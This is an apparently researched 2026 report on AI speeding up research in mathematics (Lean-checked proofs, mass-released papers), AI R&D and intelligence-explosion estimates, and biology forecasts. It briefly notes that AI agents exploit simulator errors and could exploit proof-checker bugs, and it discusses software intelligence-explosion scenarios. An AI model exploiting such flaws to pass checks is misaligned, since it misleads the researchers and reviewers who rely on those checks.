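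Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but they are often crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's errors. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to discard weak ideas rather than to confirm strong ones. Existing records, such as hospital data, are similarly limited because they mostly show correlations rather than causes.

Robots also can't make cells grow faster. A project that needs 20 rounds of experiments, each with 10 days of growth and 1 day of planning and analysis, would take 220 days. If AI did the planning and analysis instantly, the project would take 20 fewer days. If AI instead chose experiments well enough to finish in 8 rounds, it would take 132 fewer days.

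## Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026: more proofs than people can absorb

Of all research fields, mathematics and theoretical computer science come closest to needing only cognitive labour, because a computer can both look for a proof and check it. In autumn 2026, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and solved hundreds of other open problems. Volunteers used computers to check the Riemann proof in about a day, but experts needed weeks to understand the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Researchers now lack enough time to read, explain and judge new results, and they disagree about how much that matters.

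### Research that fits inside a computer

Pure mathematics has no delay comparable to a drug company's wait for patients or a biologist's wait for cells to grow, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. The problem, the proposed solutions and the decisive checks can all be handled on a computer, so the result of one attempt can feed straight into the next.

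The degree-diameter problem is a simple example. The goal is to build the largest possible network in which no point has more than a given number of links and no two points are more than a given number of steps apart. With at most three links and two steps, the largest network has ten points. For most larger cases nobody knows the answer, so a public table lists the best known network for each of 126 combinations. A computer can check a new entry by counting links and steps. Between January and 7 October 2026, contributors replaced entries 192 times, in 80 of the 126 combinations. DeBardeleben warns that older records are incomplete and that the timing alone doesn't prove AI caused the increase.

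Most mathematics is harder to check than a network whose links a computer can count, because a proof is an argument. Until recently, another mathematician had to read the proof to check it.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs as code. A small program at its core, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier theorems. Users share a library of proved results, called Mathlib, that later authors can build on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this sharing makes Lean faster to use as more people contribute.

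Lean can't check whether the code states the theorem its author intended. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no whole numbers above zero satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The statement looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A Lean expert would notice this at once, but statements that rely on long definitions are much harder to check. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

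Buzzard would also ask whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it states, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. His computer ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores.

The worry about bugs grew in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a brief surge of bugs in Lean and similar systems, although he had not seen an AI agent exploit one without being asked. He responded by building a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

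The Riemann proof passed all these tests quickly. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checkers had accepted it. One checker took only 28 minutes, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which helped. By contrast, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, waits at least two years after publication before it considers an award.

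A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the paper released with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen studied OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one (described in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Someone who wants to learn from the paper therefore still has to check its argument.

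### Three famous problems and 722 papers

In 2002, Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose a computer has a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and some choice of values satisfies 99% of them. Khot conjectured that finding values that satisfy even 1% is NP-hard, which means no fast method exists unless every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. OpenAI released a proof on 6 October.

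3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to meet a list of simple conditions. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps this takes must grow at least as fast as c^n for some fixed c above 1. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October with an algorithm that takes roughly e^(n/√log n) steps, which grows slightly more slowly than c^n for any such c. Anthropic refuted it independently, and its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) dates the core discovery to 16 October.

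The Riemann hypothesis implies that the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly the square root of x. In early October an OpenAI model proved a weaker bound of about x^(7/8), the first of its kind. For x = 10¹⁶, the weaker bound allows an error of about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the hypothesis. Alpöge's proof came six weeks later.

The Unique Games proof and the weaker bound on primes were part of a much larger release. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 722 papers on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems posed.

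Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, excluding failed attempts. If each of the 4,000 attempts cost that much, the total was $1,000 to $11,000 for each of the 372 problems. Willison (2026) raised the same point about failures in August, when OpenAI announced ten results at under $2,000 each without saying how many attempts had failed. Some results cost far more, such as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, on which it spent at least $15 million in computing.

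### Papers waiting for readers

Only about 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, which left roughly 400 for people to check in the usual way. OpenAI soon withdrew three of these because of a sign error. It repaired 14 papers in all, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Of 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

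Correct papers can still be very hard to learn from. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. She called OpenAI's paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), writes in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that she then spent nearly all her time on the proof, working with Khot, other experts and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About three weeks after the release, she could explain the proof's main new idea, an unusual error-correcting code, in a two-hour talk.

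If each of the 372 problems took one expert a month of full-time work, the release would take 31 person-years. Thousands of mathematicians could share the work and finish within months. But only a handful of people may be able to read a given paper, and they would fall behind if releases of this size came every month.

The Riemann proof is a harder case. Alpöge did not publish a written version because it ran to more than 250,000 pages. One person reading ten pages a day, 250 days a year, would need a century to finish it. Mathematicians will have to extract a much shorter argument, which Aaronson expects to take years.

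AI can do some of this work too. A blogger quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) says that "Lance", apparently the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, got a more readable version of the Unique Games proof by asking Claude for one. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs of that result within days. AI also helps people check human work faster. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after the post, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

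The companies also decide how much explaining to leave to others. The day before OpenAI's release, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman published faster algorithms for two classic problems, using a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. Anthropic had paid them to turn the model's output into a readable paper. Aaronson sees drawbacks in both approaches. OpenAI's release started a race to do work that may bring little credit, while Anthropic's approach lets a company choose who presents its results.

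### Conferences and hiring

Lean has also changed how researchers claim credit. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a timestamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. This rewards speed and makes explaining the proof less urgent.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly listed 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 in earlier years. If the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper can get only about half as much attention. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now limits authors to five submissions, publishes all submissions with their authors' names and requires a video in which an author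 explains the work. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

An author who understands the proof can make the video quickly. The video is weaker evidence of understanding than a live conversation, because an author can read out an explanation that AI wrote. Making submissions public may deter more people from submitting careless work, since a careless paper now damages its author's reputation even if the committee rejects it.

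STOC has also tried to catch mistakes before they reach reviewers. Its *Experimental Program* for the 2026 conference offered authors feedback from a version of Google's Gemini built for mathematical rigour. In a guest post on Aaronson's blog, Pravesh Kothari, Raghu Meka and Prasad Raghavendra suggest a larger change, a separate track for short papers that introduce new definitions, questions or theories. Authors would supply a Lean certificate instead of written proofs, and reviewers would judge only the ideas. This would save a lot of reviewing time, but someone would still have to check that each formal statement matches the paper.

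A long list of papers is also weaker evidence about a job candidate than it used to be. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) reports a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three works a candidate has produced since July 2026, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then gain little from a fourth paper. The test takes time, but a committee only has to give it to the people it might hire.

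Other fields face a similar surge. NIH, for example, has received a record number of grant applications. Reviewers in these fields have no equivalent of Lean. A computer can check a biologist's statistics, but it can't confirm that the cells were uncontaminated or that the experiment would work again. Mathematicians can at least have a machine check whether a proof is correct and spend their own time judging whether the result is interesting.

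### Whether people need to understand the proofs

A theorem is true whether or not anyone has read its proof. Engineers already rely on many theorems whose proofs they have never studied, and AI systems can build on each other's results without waiting for people. In OpenAI's release, four other papers cite the weaker bound on primes. David Hilbert famously asked whether any algorithm can tell which equations have whole-number solutions. Another paper in the release extends this problem to fractions, and its proof depends on two other new results in the release.

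Formal checking matters more when a result depends on a chain of papers. If each of three papers has a 95% chance of being correct, a result that needs all three has only an 86% chance. Checking the proofs in Lean can remove most of this risk, even if no one understands them.

Kothari, Meka and Raghavendra argue that people want more than a list of true statements. They imagine a machine in 1965 that could determine, for any computational problem, whether a fast algorithm exists. Researchers would still have asked why some problems have fast algorithms and others don't, and the theory of NP-completeness would still have been a great achievement because it identifies a pattern among the hard problems. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of papers could do many new things with them, some of practical value. But he adds that this is a reason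 to keep people at the centre of mathematics only if we are unwilling to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too.

People also still choose most of the questions. OpenAI's model worked on problems that mathematicians had already formulated, some of them decades ago. Google DeepMind's Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians work to understand them and decide what to pursue next. But choosing questions may not remain a human task. Kothari and colleagues concede that AI might come up with good definitions, and DeBardeleben concedes that capable agents should make selecting questions easier.

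AI can settle questions that people have already posed without waiting for them to understand the answers, but human understanding still limits research that depends on a person noticing that a new idea applies elsewhere. Duraisamy's tenfold limit for pure mathematics therefore holds only if people must still do the part that AI cannot. If AI also learns to choose problems and apply what it proves, that limit disappears, although people may then know little of what the field has discovered.

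### When a theorem matters outside mathematics

Most of the autumn's results have no immediate use. Aaronson wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical implications of any result in the OpenAI release. The weaker bound on primes, for instance, removes the need for random choices in some tests for whether a number is prime, but the random versions are already fast.

The new algorithms also save very little work at realistic input sizes. One algorithm from Williams and Alman decides whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero in about n^1.9992 steps, instead of about n². For a million numbers, that saves about 1% of the work, even if each step takes no longer than before. Older algorithms for 3-SAT already took about 1.31ⁿ steps for n variables. Taken at face value, the formula for OpenAI's algorithm gives fewer steps only above roughly a million variables, where the number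 of steps has more than 100,000 digits.

Aaronson thinks people who dwell on this misunderstand how mathematics helps the rest of science, because the help is usually indirect and slow. RSA encryption, invented in 1977, uses a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. This application required computers and someone to see the connection. AI might shorten the search for such connections, but it can't make a theorem useful before the technology that uses it exists.

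Cryptography is different because it is already in use, so a mathematical weakness can matter at once. Aaronson noticed that OpenAI's release contained no cryptography, and heard that AI companies had quietly begun to test whether their models could break it. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said the public faced no immediate threat. Both nevertheless brought forward their own move to newer US standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, to the first half of 2027. They could plan to switch within seven months because the US government had already published those standards in 2024, after a selection process of about eight years.

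## AI research: abundant programmers and limited computing power

AI companies use their own systems to build better ones, and by 2026 AI agents were writing most of the code at leading companies. Research sped up much less than one might expect from the amount of code, because people still had to choose and check the work, and testing an idea takes scarce computing power. Unlike other fields, AI research produces cognitive labour, so a better system can do more of the next round of research, and each gain may speed up the next. Researchers disagree about whether limited computing power would stop this feedback from growing ever stronger.

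### What it takes to improve AI software

AI software includes the algorithms, the training data and the code that companies use to build and run a model. People or AI agents have to write the code and analyse results. They need computing power for experiments, because they usually test an idea by training a model with it. They also need training data and the judgement to decide what is worth trying.

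OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how an idea gets into a finished model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs, and add it to the main training run if it works. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

Companies can use better software almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) therefore focuses on a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software so quickly that years of progress happen in months or less. The co-authors include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

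### More code and more experiments

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, its agents had worked fewer total hours than its people. Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown a lot too, so the increase can't be attributed to agents alone. More than half of the tasks agents completed that would take a person four to eight hours still required at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

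Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its AI system, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

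Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but if nobody would have spent four years on them, they were not worth four years of research. Reviewing the new code has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

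Chan and colleagues report a measure closer to research itself. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

### Trials with programmers

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, asked 16 experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. Willison suspected at the time that the tools had a steep learning curve.

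METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are compatible with anything from a substantial speed-up to a 9% slowdown.

METR thinks these results probably understate the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed had chosen not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. The second trial is therefore weak evidence about how much the newer agents help.

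METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. This difference could arise if people use AI for quick jobs they would otherwise skip, such as building an interactive dashboard that their project doesn't need. Even the value figures may be too high. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

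### From more code to faster progress

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates how much more research eight times as much code would produce. If Anthropic's researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code and other work combine like a geometric average, eight times the code produces √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up half of the work could at most double output. Kwa gets a larger gain by assuming that more code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. The amount of code is some evidence for this, because researchers would have had a use for at most twice as much if code could not replace anything else. Kwa's estimate also hardly depends on the exact elasticity of substitution, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for any elasticity from 0.5 to 2.

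However, this reasoning assumes researchers write extra code only when it helps their research. Kwa admits that people at METR now generate plenty of code they barely need. AI may also write more lines for the same task. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Adjusting for this could reduce the gain to about 2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree.

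AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because they still share a limited amount of computing power. Kwa uses a formula that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same computing power, 2.5 times the labour makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) estimates that doubling the pace would take about 5 times the labour, and disputes an Anthropic estimate that implies about 40 times.

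Anthropic said in August 2026 that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That is compatible with Kwa's estimate. Improvements in the models would be more direct evidence, but METR (2026) points out that these appear only after a company has trained a new model. Measuring AI's contribution would then require separating it from the contributions of human researchers and additional computing power.

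### When progress speeds itself up

The feedback would be strongest if AI could do all of the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run enough AI agents to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and an agent uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that the agents are as good as human experts, cost no more to run than today's, and use all of the company's computing capacity, leaving none for customers.

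Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up progress depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but the next doubling is usually harder. If r is 2, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much work as the last one, and twice as many researchers can finish it in about 70% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work, so twice as many researchers need twice as long.

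The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

If r is 0.5, AI keeps improving, but ever more slowly. If r is 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall below one at some point. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) tentatively estimates that after full automation, software could improve by the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress before reaching its limits.

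An r above one is not unusual. For Moore's law it was about 5, since transistor counts grew about five times as fast as research effort. But chips did little of the research on later chips, so better chips sped up that research only slightly.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in a post for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

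The year-and-a-half figure depends on both r and how much additional researchers speed up progress. The estimates behind it imply that twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. If twice as many researchers only doubled the pace and r stayed the same, a tenfold acceleration would take nearly two years.

The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% range for language models is 1.1 to 3.2, while the ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.7 and 0.4. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, but fields borrow from one another. Language models, for example, use a technique inspired by work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for progress, not yearly figures.

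They also measured research effort using OpenAI's spending on computing power and its staff numbers since 2022. Those figures imply an r just under one. The true value could be higher, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly.

Computing power grew very quickly over the period these estimates cover. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on that growth, so r could be lower if computing power stayed fixed. The formula comes from studies of whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. It may not hold for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

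The calculation also treats better AI as more researchers of the same ability. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would contribute little to AI research today, and one exceptional researcher might do what thousands of ordinary ones cannot. If AI systems become more capable as well as cheaper to run, r could be higher than these estimates.

### Whether researchers can replace computing power

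Ho and Whitfill guess that about two thirds of AI research spending goes on computing power. If labour and computing power combine like a geometric average, with weights of one third and two thirds, doubling only the number of researchers raises research effort by 26%. The effective r is then a third of the original estimates, or 0.4 to 0.6, and progress fades. With Kwa's weight of 0.55 for labour, r would be between 0.7 and 1.05, so a modest change in the assumed weight can determine whether progress fades or speeds up.

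A geometric average also assumes an elasticity of substitution of one. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power became cheaper relative to salaries, the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests an elasticity of 2.58, meaning that computing power and employees can easily replace each other.

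They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. Models grew faster than computing power got cheaper, so on this assumption each experiment became more expensive relative to salaries. The companies did not replace experiments with staff, and the estimated elasticity of substitution was -0.10, effectively zero. In that case, hiring more researchers would achieve nothing unless the companies could also run more experiments.

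Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. They based this on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, this fixed ratio implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could seriously distort the result.

The number of experiments a company can run depends heavily on how large an experiment must be to be useful. Suppose a company can afford 300 experiments a year, each a thousandth the size of its largest training run, and then trains a model with ten times as much computing power as that run. The same research budget pays for only 30 experiments if they must still be a thousandth the size of the largest run, but for 300 if experiments of the old size are still informative.

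Researchers can predict some properties of large models from very small ones, but small tests can also mislead. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. In April 2026 Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, their result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

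A company can also get more improvements from the same chips by picking more promising experiments, just as a drug company makes more discoveries by testing more promising molecules.

More efficient algorithms are a less certain solution. They reduce the computing power each experiment needs, but they also let the company train a stronger model with the same chips. If the models used in experiments have to improve along with the strongest model it can train, the company can't run any more experiments than before.

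Even if computing power does limit progress, the limit may be a long way off. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that with an elasticity of about 0.83, unlimited cognitive labour would make progress up to 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, it would at most double the pace.

Computing power already seems scarce at OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing power that researchers used to train models of Astra's class fell by 59%, but increased training of other models quickly made up for about 85% of the fall.

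### Data, training time and chips

Companies trained earlier models largely on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can check the answers. Agents can test many AI research ideas in a similar way. In biology, the answer often has to come from a laboratory. Rapid progress in AI research might therefore produce systems that are much better at programming and only somewhat better at biology.

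Training also takes time, and the longest runs can last three months or more. If every improvement needed a new three-month run, a company could complete only four rounds a year, however many agents it had. It can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further, and more efficient methods can shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much time this could save.

Anthropic thinks that chip production or the electricity grid could turn out to be the main limit. So far, computing power is still growing quickly, about threefold a year by Kwa's estimate. By the formula above, that growth would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year, even with no additional labour. Progress could therefore remain rapid even if better software alone could not sustain it.

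### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Computing power came up as a limiting factor in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty lay in telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many.

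Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers know more about the newest systems, but their employers also need to impress investors. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before agents wrote most of the code at these companies.

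More recent evidence suggests that AI's judgement is improving but is still well behind that of good researchers. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next, with another Claude model judging the answers. Its best model of November 2025 suggested a better step 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. At OpenAI, high-level planning still made up very little of what agents produced in August 2026.

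Running an agent for longer does not necessarily make up for weak judgement. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR in which an agent is like a robot picking apples. The robot is cheap and may find some apples that people have missed, but it can't reach the higher branches. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of an expert's work, but running the same agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth.

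## How much cheap reasoning could speed up a single field

Better AI adds workers to AI research but doesn't increase the supply of cells, patients or telescope time in other fields. In Benjamin Jones's model of research, with the inputs he considers reasonable, a field would progress only about twice as fast if the machines it already uses became infinitely productive. For a tenfold gain, AI would also have to take over about half of the tasks that researchers do themselves. Both results depend on a number that economists have measured only for teams of people, and neither accounts for the possibility that better reasoning reduces the number of experiments a field needs.

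### Amodei's forecast for biology

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a given task would benefit from more intelligence. These returns can be low when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

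Amodei lists five things that would still limit progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have too few accelerator results to choose between their many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that even a far more capable AI could predict them only slightly further ahead. Progress is also limited by the laws, ethics and habits that restrict what people can do, and by the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by developing a cell test to replace one in live animals.

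Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes.

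Amodei doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and not everything works the first time. But many projects could run at once, so he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

Better reasoning might have shortened the 25 years between the discovery of CRISPR and its development as a gene-editing tool, but by less than that span suggests, because part of the time went on collecting data. In the 1980s biologists had seen only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. They recognised fragments of viruses in it after sequencing many more genomes, and an experiment in 2007 showed that it protects bacteria from infection.

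The forecast also assumes that a drug can get through trials in about a year. Amodei points out that Covid-19 vaccines took nine months and says regulators arguably should have approved them in about two. In Moderna's trial, the gap between doses and the wait for immunity took 42 days, so two months would have left less than three weeks to see who fell ill. Amodei argues more convincingly that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work. A trial needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect an effect twice as large. A larger effect doesn't help much with slow processes such as ageing, and Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan without being able to confirm it within the decade.

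Agrawal and colleagues warn that the heads of AI companies may be too optimistic, because bold forecasts help them raise money. The 5 to 10 years in Amodei's forecast start only once the AI he describes exists, so the forecast is hard to test so far.

### Jones's model

Jones addresses Amodei's question by modeling a laboratory, or a whole field, with a fixed budget. Its research consists of many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a fraction called the automation share. Machines include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The laboratory uses a machine for a task only if the machine is cheaper than a person.

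The rate of progress is proportional to an average of what the laboratory gets done on each task:

progress = (average of rᶿ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

Here r is the output of one task, and θ (theta) determines how much a weak task holds back the rest. The formula gives the arithmetic average when θ is 1, the geometric average when θ is 0, and the harmonic average when θ is -1. As θ falls further, the average depends more on the weakest task. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ), so θ = -1 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

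The laboratory divides its budget to progress as fast as possible. To do this, it spends on each task an amount proportional to the task's unit cost raised to the power b, where b = θ/(θ − 1). The rate of progress is then proportional to the budget times J^(−1/b), where J is the sum of these powers over all tasks.

Let s be the share of the budget that goes on machines. Machine tasks then also make up a share s of J. If machines become infinitely productive, their tasks cost nothing and J shrinks to (1 − s) of its former size. This gives the limit:

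maximum speed-up = (1 − s)^(−1/b)

Jones sets θ at -1, so b is ½ and the exponent is -2. In official figures for the United States and other rich countries, labour is about two thirds of research spending, so s is about one third. The maximum speed-up is then (2/3)⁻², or 2.25.

Amdahl's law alone would give a speedup of 1.5, because a third of the work disappears. The laboratory also no longer needs to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many people, which raises the total speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

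But AI can't replace every machine. A laboratory also pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as telescopes. If AI does half of the machine tasks, even infinitely productive AI eliminates only a sixth of the spending, and the limit is (5/6)⁻², or 1.44.

### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ (rho) of their tasks and machines become infinitely productive at everything else, the limit becomes (ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b). If AI takes over 25% of human tasks, ρ is 0.75 and ρ(1 − s) is 0.75 × 2/3 = ½, so progress becomes at most 4 times as fast. If AI takes over 90%, progress becomes at most 225 times as fast.

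The table adds cases in which machines improve by a finite amount. It uses Jones's formula and his assumption that machines can do half of all research tasks at the start.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than now | Machines 10 times as productive | Machines 100 times as productive | Machines infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
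| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

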